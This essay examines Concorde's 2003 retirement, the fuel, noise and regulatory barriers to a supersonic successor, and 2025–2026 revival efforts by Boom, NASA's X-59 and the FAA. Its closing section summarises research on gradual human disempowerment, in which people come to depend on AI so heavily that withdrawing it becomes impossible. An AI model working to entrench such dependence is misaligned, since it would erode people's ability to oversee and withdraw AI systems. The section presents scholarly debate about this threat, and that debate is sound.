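Not everyone under the flight path was pleased that Concorde was retiring. Reuters' *New York residents reflect on British Airways Concorde* (2003) describes an Italian restaurant in Howard Beach that shook whenever Concorde flew over. The bartender complained about the noise, but the owner said he felt bad about the retirement because people would lose their jobs.

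### Farewells

Elsewhere the mood was closer to mourning, and people rushed to buy tickets. On the day of the announcement, British Airways put Concorde return tickets on sale for £3,999, less than half the usual fare. Kamp found that flights after that were full or nearly full, with first-time passengers among the regulars. Air France had less success, and its last flight to New York, at the end of May, left Paris with 58 passengers, according to The Washington Times (2003).

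In October an American television programme auctioned two seats on British Airways' final flight for charity. The programme valued the package, which included hotels and a limousine, at $25,000. A doctor from Ohio won it with a bid of $60,300, and told Reuters that a rival had typed in $65,000 a second or two too late.

Heathrow built a 1,000-seat grandstand for the last landings, and every seat was taken well in advance, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Opaque nets went up beside nearby roads to stop drivers slowing down to look. Associated Press' *Heading home, Concorde takes final flight* reported that the police and the airport expected many thousands of people, and that three Concordes were due to land almost together, one carrying competition winners from Edinburgh. A month later, a crowd cheered from behind the fences as the very last flight landed near Bristol, according to NPR.

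Some of the people most upset had never flown on Concorde. Kathryn Packwood, an English vet, ran a group called Friends of Concorde and wrote poems about the aircraft. She told Kamp that it had inspired her to get a pilot's licence. People like her lost no travelling time, so they do not appear in the table above. They lost the sight of the aircraft, and perhaps a belief that technology only moves forward. Even Lord Marshall, the chairman of British Airways, who had helped make the decision, called it "a huge backward step for technology".

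Smith (2003), in *Concorde and the mothballing of ambition*, argued that the real problem was that nobody had built anything even as good since Concorde, which should have been out of date long before 2003. He thought the people mourning its retirement were mourning the wrong thing.

The crowds and the auction show how strongly some people felt, but they are poor evidence of what the wider public thought, because the people who turned up were the ones who cared. Only a poll of a representative sample could show how many others were sorry to see Concorde go, and how many would have paid something to keep it flying.

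### Consent, acquiescence and indifference

Whether people accepted the loss depends on what "accepted" means. They may have consented to it, acquiesced despite objecting because they had no say, or been indifferent and hardly noticed.

The public as a whole had no chance to consent to Concorde's retirement, because nobody held a vote on it. The two airlines agreed to it, though British Airways may have done so under pressure. Campaigners in Queens had been asking for it for a quarter of a century.

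Companies that had stopped buying Concorde tickets and moved their executives to cheaper flights had changed only their own plans. This does not mean they agreed that Concorde should stop flying for everyone, and they may have been relying on the option to return.

The remaining regulars and the enthusiasts acquiesced in the retirement. Frost thought it "almost Luddite", and fans filled a website with angry messages to British Airways, but they could do nothing about it. Neither could the members of the public who supported Virgin Atlantic's bid for the aircraft. The regulars adapted quickly, but this doesn't mean they agreed with the decision, since the next flight to New York was only a few hours away.

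Concorde's retirement was forced on the people who lost it, just as its arrival had been forced on residents near Kennedy Airport. Those residents fought to keep it out in the 1970s, lost in court, and put up with the noise until 2003.

Most people were probably indifferent, at least as travellers. They had never used Concorde, could not have afforded it, and went on flying as before. But the evidence for this is mostly the small number of passengers, and Packwood's example is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since people can care about a thing they never expect to use. Taxpayers also had a different kind of claim, because they had paid for the aircraft's development.

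### What a refusal would have looked like

If the British or French government had been unwilling to lose Concorde, it could have subsidised the service again, bought the aircraft, or pressed Airbus to go on supporting them.

On the day of the announcement, the Liberal Democrat MP Richard Younger-Ross put down an early day motion, which lets MPs record an opinion but rarely leads to a debate. In it, he asked the House of Commons to say that it "accepts, but with regret" the airlines' decision and to congratulate everyone who had built and run the aircraft, but he did not ask for a rescue. Thirty of the 659 MPs signed the motion, the last of them three days before the final flight.

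Ministers did not offer one either. In the July answer recorded in Hansard, they left supersonic travel to the airlines and did not mention public money for Concorde or a successor.

Passengers could also have opposed the loss of Concorde by buying tickets to keep it flying, but too few did until the airlines had already decided to retire it.

The clearest call in Parliament for the state to reverse the decision came in 2006, three years after Concorde retired. A group of MPs proposed that the government return one Concorde to service as an aircraft for the royal family, according to UK Defence Journal's *The failed bid to use Concorde as Britain’s Air Force One*. They did not ask for the passenger service to resume.

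## Why has no airliner replaced it?

Manufacturers and governments on both sides of the Atlantic tried to develop a successor long before Concorde retired, but none of their designs flew. A supersonic airliner burns several times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary one, and for most of the past fifty years it could not legally fly supersonically over most land. Both problems reduce the number of customers, so the manufacturer has to charge each one more.

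### The fuel penalty

An aircraft's wings have to produce enough lift to hold up its weight, and its engines have to produce enough thrust to overcome drag, the resistance of the air. The ratio of lift to drag is how much weight the aircraft can hold up for each unit of thrust. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, puts this ratio at about 20 for subsonic airliners and no more than about 9 for supersonic ones. The supersonic ratio is lower because shock waves add drag, and good design can weaken them but not remove them.

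The Breguet range equation shows how this affects fuel consumption:

*R = (ηh / g) × (L / D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)*

*R* is the distance flown, *η* is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, *h* is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *L/D* is the lift-to-drag ratio. *W₀* and *W₁* are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the flight, so the difference between them is the weight of the fuel burned. An aircraft's range is proportional to both its engine efficiency and its lift-to-drag ratio. Extra fuel adds less and less range, because the aircraft has to carry the fuel until it burns it.

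Speed does not appear in this form of the equation. A faster aircraft spends less time in the air but burns more fuel each minute, and if the engines are equally efficient, the two effects cancel out. The IPCC found that subsonic and supersonic engines did not differ much in overall efficiency.

On the 5,550 kilometres from London to New York, a subsonic airliner with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 would burn about 15 per cent of its starting weight in fuel, and a supersonic one with a ratio of 9 would burn about 30 per cent. On the 12,100 kilometres from Los Angeles to Sydney, the figures are 29 and 54 per cent. These estimates assume that both aircraft have engines that are 40 per cent efficient, and they leave out the climb and the reserve fuel. *Global Environmental Impact of Supersonic Cruise Aircraft in the Stratosphere*, by Speth, Eastham and colleagues, describes an updated Concorde design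 that weighs 45 per cent of its maximum take-off weight when empty. With enough fuel to reach Sydney, it could carry almost no passengers, so it would have to stop for fuel on the long Pacific routes, where people would save the most time.

Supersonic aircraft also have few seats for their weight. *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (Rutherford, Eastham and colleagues, 2022) modelled a 75-seat airliner based on the plans of Boom Supersonic, an American start-up. It would weigh 191 tonnes, about as much as a small Boeing 767, but seat less than a third as many people. With twice the fuel use and under a third of the seats, it would burn more than six times as much fuel per seat. The paper's full model gave a figure of 6.9 times.

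Other estimates vary widely. In *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft*, Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford (2018) studied an earlier 55-seat version of Boom's design for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that advises regulators. They accepted the company's figures and assumed that 60 per cent of the supersonic seats were full. Boom's own estimate, reported by Button, is much lower. A table published by the American broadcaster PBS lets readers compare Concorde with an early jumbo jet.

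| Source | Supersonic aircraft | Compared with | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 | 2.8 times per person aboard |
| IPCC | Second-generation designs | Subsonic airliners | 2 or more times per passenger mile |
| Kharina and colleagues | 55 seats, Mach 2.2 | Airbus A321LR and Boeing 787-9 | 5–7 times per passenger |
| Rutherford and colleagues | 15 seats, Mach 1.4, and 75 seats, Mach 1.7 | All subsonic airliners in 2035 | 7–9 times per seat |
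| Boom | 65 seats, Mach 1.7 | Premium seats on ordinary aircraft | 2–3 times per seat |

Boom Supersonic objects that the higher estimates compare its business-class seats with a subsonic average that includes economy. The objection is reasonable, since economy passengers take up less space and are not Boom's likely customers. But Kharina and colleagues also compared supersonic seats with subsonic business class alone, and still found that the supersonic seats would use three to four times as much fuel. They estimated that fuel for a return trip between San Francisco and Tokyo would cost about $1,400 per supersonic passenger and $360 per subsonic business-class passenger, at 2018 prices.

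In its 1980 report *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, the Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress that the difference in cost between supersonic and subsonic aircraft had been shrinking and would probably keep shrinking. But subsonic airliners then became much more efficient, and any successor to Concorde had to compete with them.

### The ban of 1973

In March 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States and its coastal waters without special permission. It had proposed the rule in April 1970, while the American government was still funding its own supersonic airliner.

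The government tested sonic booms over St Louis in 1961 and over Oklahoma City in 1964. NASA concluded from the two tests that the public did not fully support routine booms.

In the rule, published in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal, the FAA argued that anyone introducing a potentially harmful activity had to show that it was acceptable. It did not claim to have proved that people would never tolerate sonic booms. Companies had asked for permission to make "acceptable" booms, but none had offered evidence of how strong an acceptable boom could be, or of any way to keep within such a limit. The FAA also doubted that it could enforce a noise limit, because pilots could not tell how loud their boom was on the ground. They could read their Mach number from a cockpit instrument, so the FAA set a speed limit of Mach 1.

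A speed limit gave manufacturers little reason to work on quieter booms, because they could get permission for regular supersonic flights over land only by showing that no measurable boom would reach the ground, even one too faint to hear. One commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it could operate. The FAA replied that the industry should bear this risk, not the public. It wanted to act early so that companies would not make major decisions hoping that overland booms would become legal.

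Most other countries also ban airliners from flying supersonically over land, so aircraft would have to slow down or fly around it, which wastes fuel and time. Speth and colleagues estimated how many people would pay for faster flights in 2035, and found that a ban over all land would remove 78 to 100 per cent of the market. Rutherford and colleagues forecast demand for 230 to 240 of the 75-seat airliners they studied if there were no restrictions, with almost a third of the flights inside North America. With the ban, they expected almost none unless economic conditions were unusually favourable.

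The two studies used the same market model, so neither independently confirms the other. Forecasts of this kind are also very uncertain. In recent research reviewed by Eastham, Wuebbles and colleagues (2025) in *CAEP ISG Update on Understanding of Potential Impacts of Supersonic Aircraft*, projected fleets range from about 160 to 6,800 aircraft.

### Airport noise and the ozone layer

DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) says the FAA added limits on supersonic aircraft's airport noise five years after the ban, in response to Concorde. Airport noise is hard to reduce because the engines that work best at Mach 2 are loud at take-off. A modern subsonic engine is quiet and efficient because its large fan pushes most of the air around the hot core at low speed, but a wide fan causes too much drag at supersonic speeds. The IPCC reports that subsonic engines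 were close to sending ten times as much air around the core as through it, while designers of supersonic engines wanted to send no more around it than through it. Concorde's engines sent all their air through the core.

Supersonic aircraft also fly in the stratosphere, close to the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The water vapour and nitrogen oxides they emit can stay in the air up to 20 times longer at 50,000 feet than at 30,000, and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone at the higher altitude. Rutherford and colleagues calculated that their fleet of about 240 airliners could cause up to 8 per cent as much ozone loss as chlorofluorocarbons did at their peak, while providing 0.6 per cent of the world's airline capacity. Cleaner fuel would not solve this problem, because burning it produces about as much nitrogen oxide and slightly more water vapour.

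### How a small market gets smaller

Developing an aircraft costs much the same whether the manufacturer sells 20 or 2,000. The Concorde programme cost over £1.7 billion, or more than £120 million for each of the 14 aircraft that went to airlines. British Airways paid about £22 million for each of its seven, and taxpayers covered most of the difference.

A private manufacturer would have to recover all its costs, including development, from its customers. Suppose that development costs $10 billion, that investors want $1 billion a year in return, and that each aircraft carries 50,000 passengers a year. Suppose also that a ticket would cost $4,000 without any charge for development. If demand at that fare would support 100 aircraft, each $100 added to the fare would reduce that number by ten.

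If the manufacturer plans for 100 aircraft, it has to add $200 to each ticket. At the resulting fare of $4,200, there are only enough passengers for 80 aircraft, so the charge rises to $250 and a few more passengers are lost. The "full market" columns of the table show this process, which settles at 72 aircraft and a charge of $276. The "half market" columns show what happens if a ban on overland flight halves the number of passengers at every fare.

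| Round | Full market: aircraft | Charge per ticket | Half market: aircraft | Charge per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200 | 50 | $400 |
| 2 | 80 | $250 | 30 | $667 |
| 3 | 75 | $267 | 17 | $1,200 |
| 4 | 73 | $273 | 0 | – |

With half the passengers, no fare covers the cost of development, so a sensible manufacturer never starts. These numbers are invented, but Speth and colleagues expect a ban to remove far more than half the market. A government can solve this problem by paying for development, as Britain and France did. A manufacturer can also try to make the market much bigger, which was the plan behind the most ambitious attempt to replace Concorde.

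### Three abandoned successors

The first American attempt began in 1963, when the FAA launched a programme for a 300-seat airliner that would fly faster than Mach 2. Boeing won the contract with its 2707. In 1971, before a prototype had flown, the government cancelled the aircraft because of high costs and slow development. The IPCC also reports strong opposition over possible damage to the ozone layer, as well as concern about airport noise and the economics.

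In the 1990s British Aerospace and Aérospatiale, the heirs to the Concorde programme, studied a larger successor called Alliance. It never went into development, for reasons that are not entirely clear. To reduce airport noise, European engine companies at the time proposed an engine with an additional fan in the middle, which would take in extra air at take-off and much less in the cruise.

NASA's High Speed Research programme began in 1990. Its vision was a 300-seat airliner flying at Mach 2.4, with tickets costing no more than those on comparable slower flights (NASA, 2000). *Status of NASA High-Speed Research Program* gives a projected market of more than 500 aircraft between 2000 and 2015, worth over $200 billion. By 1997, the first production aircraft was due in about 2013 (National Research Council, *U.S. Supersonic Commercial Aircraft*, 1997).

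The programme ran into trouble in 1998. Doyle reported that Boeing, the main industrial partner, asked for engines quieter than the airport rules required, at no extra cost. Members of the research team admitted that current technology could not meet the noise target, and Norris reported that the planned date had slipped by as much as ten years, to 2020. Boeing then withdrew. It was losing orders for its existing aircraft during the Asian financial crisis, and its programme manager told the Los Angeles Times (1999), "It just wasn’t clear to us that we could make a salable commercial airplane."

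According to Warwick, NASA's administrator said the agency stopped the research because Boeing had left. NASA also needed money for the International Space Station, and it cut aeronautics research by $300 million that year. Wilhite and Shaw (2000), who worked at NASA, wrote that laboratory and medium-scale tests had been promising. The programme ended before anyone could test the technology at full size, so its cancellation does not prove that the aircraft was impossible.

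### Too expensive, or illegal?

Some people conclude from this history that supersonic travel was never worth its cost to most travellers. Speth and colleagues estimated that a 60-seat airliner flying at Mach 1.6 would have to charge an extra $185 to $281 for each hour it saved. Under the official American method of valuing travel time, that price would suit a business traveller earning about $370,000 to $560,000 a year. Even with no restrictions on where supersonic aircraft could fly, the largest market they found was 2.5 per cent of world airline capacity.

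The speed of subsonic airliners supports this view. In 1973 the FAA hoped that its ban would encourage designs that cruised efficiently close to Mach 1, which would have been faster than existing jets and still legal. But airliners have stayed at around 85 per cent of the speed of sound for decades because going faster burns too much fuel, according to The New Daily (2025).

Supporters of supersonic aircraft reply that speed also saves money, because a faster aircraft can make more trips a day. The IPCC thought this might let a large supersonic airliner compete. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that higher productivity did not necessarily mean profit. Concorde is an example, because it never had enough passengers to keep it busy.

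Others blame regulation. A successor needed to attract only enough travellers to pay for its development, but the ban on supersonic flight over land removed most of the routes where it might have found them. Eli Dourado, an economist who has worked for Boom, argues that decades of research had already shown how quiet a sonic boom needed to be, so the FAA could have given manufacturers a target to design for by setting a noise limit in the 1980s or 1990s.

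The abandoned programmes only partly support this argument. The government cancelled the Boeing 2707 two years before the ban took effect, although the FAA had already proposed the ban. NASA's programme failed because of airport noise, cost and Boeing's doubts about sales. By then, designers had accepted the ban and were planning for long ocean routes and slower flight over populated land, but they still could not make the aircraft profitable. Concorde was the only supersonic airliner on the North Atlantic, the best ocean route, for 27 years, and no company thought it worth competing there.

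The ban also protected people on the ground from sonic booms, a harm that the market forecasts leave out. Rutherford and colleagues cite an earlier projection that, if manufacturers met their sales targets, people in parts of the United States and Western Europe could hear a boom as often as every five minutes. If fares had included compensation for everyone under the flight paths, they would have been higher and the market smaller.

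The fuel penalty is enough to explain why supersonic travel never became ordinary, but not why there was not even a small fleet for people willing to pay. The ban probably mattered here, because it made an already small market too small to repay the cost of development. In 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, which would show how much the ban has reduced the market.

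## How far have attempts to bring back supersonic travel got?

By December 2026 no airline had carried a passenger faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, and nobody had built another supersonic airliner. Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft and run the central part of an engine. NASA was flying a research aircraft that it hoped would be quiet enough to fly over towns, and the FAA had proposed lifting its 1973 ban.

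One serious attempt had already failed. The American company Aerion designed the AS2, a business jet for about ten passengers that would fly at Mach 1.4. Boeing invested in it, General Electric was working on the engine, and Aerion valued its order backlog at more than $11 billion. But customers pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, and Aerion expected to spend about $4 billion before the first delivery. It closed in May 2021 because it could not raise the money to go into production.

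### Boom's test aircraft

Boom's XB-1 was a one-seat aircraft about a third of the size of the airliner Boom plans to build. On 28 January 2025 it went supersonic three times over the Mojave Desert in California, reaching Mach 1.12. Boom retired it after its last flight, on 10 February, when it reached Mach 1.18. The flights showed that a private company could design and fly a supersonic jet, but they did not test the engine Boom needs for its airliner, because the XB-1 used three old General Electric military engines.

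Boom reported that no audible sonic boom reached the ground on the January flight. This was because of an effect called Mach cut-off, which Aerion had also planned to use. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour in air at 15°C, but at only about 660 in the cold air at cruising height. As a shock wave travels down into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and its path bends upwards. If the aircraft's speed over the ground is lower than the speed of sound at ground level, the shock wave turns upwards before reaching the ground.

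The highest Mach number an aircraft can fly without a boom on the ground is therefore

*M = (a₀ + w) / a₁*

where *a₀* is the speed of sound at the ground, *a₁* is the speed of sound at the aircraft's height, and *w* is the headwind at that height (negative for a tailwind). The table applies this to a day with no wind at ground level, and compares the result with an ordinary jet flying at Mach 0.85.

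| Wind at cruising height | Highest Mach number | Speed over the ground | Ordinary jet | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mph headwind | 1.30 | 760 mph | 461 mph | 65% |
| None | 1.15 | 760 mph | 561 mph | 35% |
| 100 mph tailwind | 1.00 | 760 mph | 661 mph | 15% |

On a 2,500-mile flight across the United States in still air, the aircraft would save about 70 minutes, which is useful but much less than Concorde saved on Atlantic crossings.

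Mach cut-off works for an aircraft of any size, because it depends on the air and not on the strength of the shock wave. But the crew has to know the temperature and wind all the way down to the ground. A mistake could make the sonic boom louder than usual for people below, because the shock waves bunch together where they turn, and they could turn at ground level. Boom plans to have software calculate the right speed from weather data during the flight.

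### Overture and its orders

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 and 60,000 feet. It would use Mach cut-off over land and fly at full speed over the sea, where it would make a sonic boom, as Concorde did. At Mach 1.7, the 3,450 miles from London to New York would take about half an hour longer than at Concorde's speed, so passengers would regain most of the time saving they lost when Concorde retired in 2003.

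According to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from three airlines. Most are options, which give an airline the right but not the obligation to buy an aircraft.

| Airline | Ordered | Options |
|---|---|---|
| United | 15 | 35 |
| American | 20 | 40 |
| Japan Airlines | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 95 |

Even the 35 orders are conditional. United will take its 15 aircraft only if they meet its requirements, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). American's agreement also requires Boom to meet performance and safety conditions before delivery. American paid a non-refundable deposit, which is a stronger commitment than a reservation alone, but neither American nor Boom published the amount.

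Almost none of the 74 options on Concorde led to a purchase, so Boom's orders are weak evidence of how many aircraft it will sell. They do suggest that three large airlines would like to own supersonic aircraft if someone else takes the risk of developing them.

When United ordered Overture jets from Boom in 2021, the two companies expected the aircraft to fly in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. In an interview released on 28 October 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "It's not going to happen in '29." He did not say whether he meant regulatory approval or the first passenger flight. Boom had at different times forecast each for 2029, according to EconoTimes.

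Kirby is almost certainly right. Concorde took nearly seven years to go from its first flight to paying passengers. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 took less than two, but their manufacturers had decades of experience. Even if Overture matched them, it would have to make its first flight by early 2028 to carry passengers by the end of 2029. Boom does not plan to test a complete engine on the ground until mid-2027.

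### An engine for data centres

Boom originally planned to use another company's engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and InternetUA reports that General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney also declined to take part. Their reluctance is understandable, given how small the market is. Boom then decided to develop its own engine, Symphony.

On 21 November 2026 Boom ran the core of its Symphony jet engine at an airport in Colorado. The core is the hot centre of the engine, where a compressor squeezes the incoming air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor. These parts had never run together before, according to Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. The core started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions a minute in a short test, while about 2,000 sensors recorded temperatures, pressures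 and vibration. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, said the team had thought the core had a less than even chance of starting at all.

Boom will use the same core in Superpower, a gas turbine that generates 42 megawatts of electricity for AI data centres. It plans to deliver the first turbine in mid-2027, years before it could deliver an airliner. The data-centre company Crusoe ordered 29 turbines in December 2025. Boom Supersonic (2026) announced a factory that would make about 48 turbines a year, with a total capacity of two gigawatts. Each Overture needs four engines, so the same number of cores would equip 12 airliners.

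The turbines could help Boom avoid the shortage of money that closed Aerion. They would bring in revenue while the airliner is still in development and spread the cost of the engine core over many more customers than a few airlines. The turbine and the airliner's engine would share more than 75 per cent of the core's parts.

They would also give Boom's engineers far more experience of the core than a test programme could. A turbine supplying a data centre might run for 8,000 hours a year, more than four times as long as Air France's whole Concorde fleet flew in 2002. Running for that long is useful for finding parts that wear out early. But a power turbine stands still and runs at a fairly steady load, while Symphony would have to take off, climb and cruise several times a day, drawing air through an intake travelling at Mach 1.7. Boom would still have to develop the large fan at the front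 of the engine and get the whole engine certified for passenger flights.

General Electric has sold aircraft engine cores for power generation for decades, but it started with engines already proven on airliners, whereas Boom is starting with power generation. The risk for supersonic travel is that a profitable turbine business would give Boom a good reason to delay its expensive airliner programme, and its investors might insist on a delay.

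### How NASA's X-59 makes a quieter boom

Mach cut-off limits an aircraft to little more than the speed of sound over land. To allow higher speeds, NASA is testing an aircraft shaped so that its boom reaches the ground as a soft thump.

An ordinary supersonic aircraft makes shock waves at its nose, wings, engine intakes and tail. On the way down, the stronger waves catch up with the weaker ones and merge into two, one at the front and one at the back, so people on the ground hear a double bang. NASA shaped the X-59 to keep its shock waves weak and separate. It has a nose section 38 feet long, small extra wings near the front, and an engine on top, where the body and wing keep the intake's shock waves away from the ground. The air pressure on the ground should then rise and fall smoothly instead of jumping.

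The target for the X-59 is 75 decibels on a scale of perceived loudness, compared with 105 for Concorde. By the usual rule that a ten-decibel increase doubles the loudness, the X-59 would sound about an eighth as loud. Aviation Week's *Inside NASA’s X-59 Low-Boom Demonstrator* likens its thump to a car door slamming 20 feet away, and Concorde's boom to hearing the door slam from inside the car.

The X-59's long nose blocks the pilot's forward view, so the pilot uses a camera and a screen. To save money, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, took parts from military aircraft, including the landing gear of an F-16 fighter and the control stick of an F-117. Peter Coen, who manages the project's integration, told Aviation Week that this made the work harder. The F-16's landing gear dates from the late 1970s, and the team had trouble finding the data for it. He thought it might have been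 simpler to take everything from one aircraft. These difficulties and the pandemic contributed to a delay of about three years, and the X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025.

The X-59 first went supersonic on 5 June 2026, reaching Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet. The pilot, Jim Less, told NASA (2026) that he felt nothing and knew his speed only from the instruments. A week later the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude at which it will fly over towns. By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 and 56,000 feet, according to *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 In First Year Of Flight Testing* (Comoglio, 2026). NASA formally took ownership of it from Lockheed Martin on 18 November, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026).

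None of these flights showed whether the X-59 is quiet, because an F-15 fighter flew beside it to monitor the tests and the F-15's booms drowned out any sound the X-59 made. The flights did show that the X-59 handles much as the computer models predicted, which gives some reason to trust the same team's predictions about noise.

### What the noise tests will measure

In August NASA expected to begin acoustic tests later in 2026, but by late November they had not begun. The team plans to place 125 recorders along a 30-mile line in the California desert and fly the X-59 over them. A probe on the F-15 will measure the shock waves close to the X-59, so researchers can compare them with the sound that reaches the ground after passing through miles of wind and uneven air. This stage should take about nine months.

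The X-59 will then fly over several American towns and cities while researchers survey the residents. NASA wants places with different climates, landscapes and populations. It is particularly interested in people indoors, where a shock wave can make things rattle. Each community would have 30 to 40 flights over about a month. The aircraft can make two supersonic passes on each flight, so residents would hear 60 to 80 thumps, or two or three a day.

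This experiment is much gentler than the 1964 one in Oklahoma City, but also much shorter. Annoyance grew during the earlier test, so a month may be too short to find out whether people who tolerate a thump at first would still tolerate it after a year, or how they would feel about dozens of thumps a day from a busy route.

The X-59 is also far lighter than an airliner, with a maximum take-off weight of 24,000 pounds, about 6 per cent of Concorde's. A heavier aircraft needs more lift, which makes stronger shock waves. Wind-tunnel tests of airliner designs between 2010 and 2013 persuaded Coen that the method would work for airliners too, but the quietest arrangement put the engines above the wing, which might make the aircraft less efficient. Even if the community tests go well, someone would still have to build a quiet airliner, and Boom has not designed Overture to be one.

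### New rules in the United States

In June 2025 President Trump directed the FAA by executive order to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The FAA signed its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline, and published it in the Federal Register on 2 July. The agency calls the ban outdated, citing better technology and flight techniques that keep sonic booms from reaching the surface (FAA, 2026).

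The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. According to *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, an aircraft could fly faster than Mach 1 over land without special permission if the pressure change at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about one-eighteenth of Concorde's boom. Operators would still have to prove that they comply, using a method they propose and the FAA approves, but they would now have a specific limit to design for.

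The limit suits Mach cut-off well. It would do little for an aircraft like Overture at its full speed of Mach 1.7, because its sonic boom would reach the ground and far exceed the limit. The market forecasts of hundreds of possible sales without a ban assumed that airliners could cruise at full speed over land, so Boom cannot expect all of those sales from this change.

The limit may not suit the X-59's approach either. Loudness depends on how suddenly the pressure changes as well as how much, and NASA's design works largely by making the change gradual. A smooth thump could therefore exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot and still bother people less than a weaker but sharper bang. The FAA describes its limit as interim and could later choose a different measure based on NASA's surveys.

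Public comments on the proposal were due by 17 August 2026 (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026). The executive order also asked for noise standards at take-off and landing, and the FAA promised a second proposal later in the year (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight*, 2026). Until a final rule takes effect, companies need permission for each test programme. The FAA granted it to Hermeus, another American start-up, in a decision published in April (*Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1*, 2026).

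Congress has also been considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights over land as long as no boom reaches the ground. The House had passed it by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by August, when Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) described it as still before Congress. The bill matters even if the FAA finishes its rule first, because a later administration could reverse a regulation more easily than a law.

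American rules apply only in American airspace. The FAA is still working with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. "If you really want a global airplane, you've got to have a global rule," Coen told Aviation Week. NASA had hoped to supply its survey results for an international meeting in 2028, but because of the X-59's delays it is now aiming for one in 2030.

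### What a revival would bring back

If Boom succeeds, supersonic travel will return after a gap of more than 26 years. The new airliner would be slower than Concorde and carry fewer people, but it might fly to more places and would not need afterburners to take off. Passengers could again cross the Atlantic in about four hours, though the fare is still unknown.

Boom's airliner would not reverse the decision of 2003, because Boom is using no Concorde airframes, engines or type certificate and has had to start a new development programme. That programme has not been quick, even though a supersonic airliner had been built before. Britain and France took 13 years to get from their treaty to the first passenger flight. Boom began work in 2014 and will take at least 15, with better computers but much less money than the two governments had.

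A revival would show that a society can recover a capability decades after giving it up, if someone is willing to pay to redo most of the work. Even if Boom runs out of money, as Aerion did, the loss may not be permanent, because another company could try. But regular passengers who were in their fifties when Concorde retired are already in their seventies, and any successor will come too late for many of them.

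## Does Concorde count against the claim that AI could not be withdrawn?

Some researchers think that people could hand over so much work to AI that they would be unable to take it back, even if they came to regret it. By contrast, when Concorde was retired in 2003, its passengers went back to slower planes. Whether Concorde is a counterexample to the researchers' claim depends on why AI would be hard to withdraw.

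### Why AI might become impossible to withdraw

The fullest version of the claim is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which hypothesises that people will lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the work that gives them that influence. At present, economies need people as workers and consumers. About 60 per cent of America's GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives people some influence even over governments they cannot vote out.

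Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken that hold, even if nobody wants people to lose influence. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and it may lose customers. It takes years to train a human expert, but a company can copy a working AI system for the cost of the computers. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, and few similar taxes or rules apply to AI. Countries face similar pressure from rivals, especially in defence.

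Human skills would then decay. If people expect AI to take over a job, fewer train for it and firms stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It can begin before AI can do the job, and it makes AI more necessary once AI can do it.

By the time people wanted to withdraw AI, they would have less power to do so. Workers cannot gain much by striking if their employer no longer needs them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, much as states with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens. Some remedies, such as state support for people who have lost their wages, could weaken people further by leaving them reliant on a government that no longer needs them.

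Laws could limit the use of AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a society gives up by limiting AI, the more companies gain by evading the limit, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues still think people can intervene now, while they have the influence to do it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system, yet be unable to stop it in practice because it has no workable alternative. Withdrawal therefore depends on whether people can still take back the work. This argument does not require AI systems to resist being switched off.

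Sienicki and Sienicki also set a demanding standard for calling disempowerment permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this standard, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date. Anyone who says the loss is permanent has to explain what made recovery unrealistic. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not show that it would.

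Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the loss of influence worse. He argues that in practice people also notice what is happening to them and organise against it, which could slow the process, split it into different paths or reverse it. He borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

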